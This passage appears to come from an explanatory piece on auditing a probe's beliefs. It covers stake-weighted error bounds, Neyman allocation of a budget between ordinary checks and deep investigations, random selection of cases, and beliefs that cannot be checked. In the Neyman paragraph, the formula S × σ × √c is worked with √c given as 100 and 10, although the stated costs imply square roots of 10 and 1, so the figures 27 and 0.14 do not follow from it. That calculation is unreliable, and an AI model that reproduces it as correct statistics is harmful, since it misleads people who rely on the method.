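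| Deep investigations, all without error | Upper limit on the stake-weighted error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% |
| 10 | 23.5% |
| 30 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 2.9% |

The investigations are also worth doing if they find errors. Three errors in 30 investigations would put the error rate for high-stakes beliefs at 10%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 27%. The stake-weighted rate would then be about 9%. The company would know that the 2% rate from its ordinary checks was badly misleading.

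Neyman allocation gives a similar answer once it takes stakes and costs into account. If a group carries a share S of the stakes, its errors have a standard deviation σ and each check costs c, the most precise estimate comes from dividing the budget in proportion to

S × σ × √c.

The company has to guess σ for the high-stakes group. If it expects 10% of those beliefs to be wrong, σ is 0.3, and the formula gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27. For the checkable group it gives 0.1 × 0.14 × 10 = 0.14. The deep investigations should therefore get over 99% of the money, even though each costs 100 times as much as an ordinary check.

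The result depends on usually rough estimates of the stakes. If every belief mattered equally, the uncheckable 5% would account for 5% of the stakes, and the same formula would allocate only about half the budget to deep investigations. Ordinary checks also reveal enough errors to show what kind of mistakes the probe makes, and they can catch a broken probe within days. A company might reasonably make a few hundred ordinary checks first, then spend most of the remaining money on deep investigations.

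It also has to avoid choosing the 30 cases by hand. Managers will want to investigate the beliefs that worry them most, which may be sensible because each investigation also settles whether that belief is true. They can put those beliefs in a separate group, check all of them, and draw at random from the rest. Investigators may instead prefer the cases that look easiest to settle, but choosing those would probably make the estimate too low.

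Some investigations will fail. If 10 of the 30 are inconclusive and the other 20 find no errors, up to a third of the sample could still be wrong. Some beliefs can't be checked now, however much the company spends, because the evidence no longer exists or the event is decades away. If half of the high-stakes beliefs can't be checked and they carry half of that group's stakes, they account for 45% of all the stakes. Even if the company investigated every other high-stakes belief and found no errors, the stake-weighted error rate could still be as high as 45.2%.
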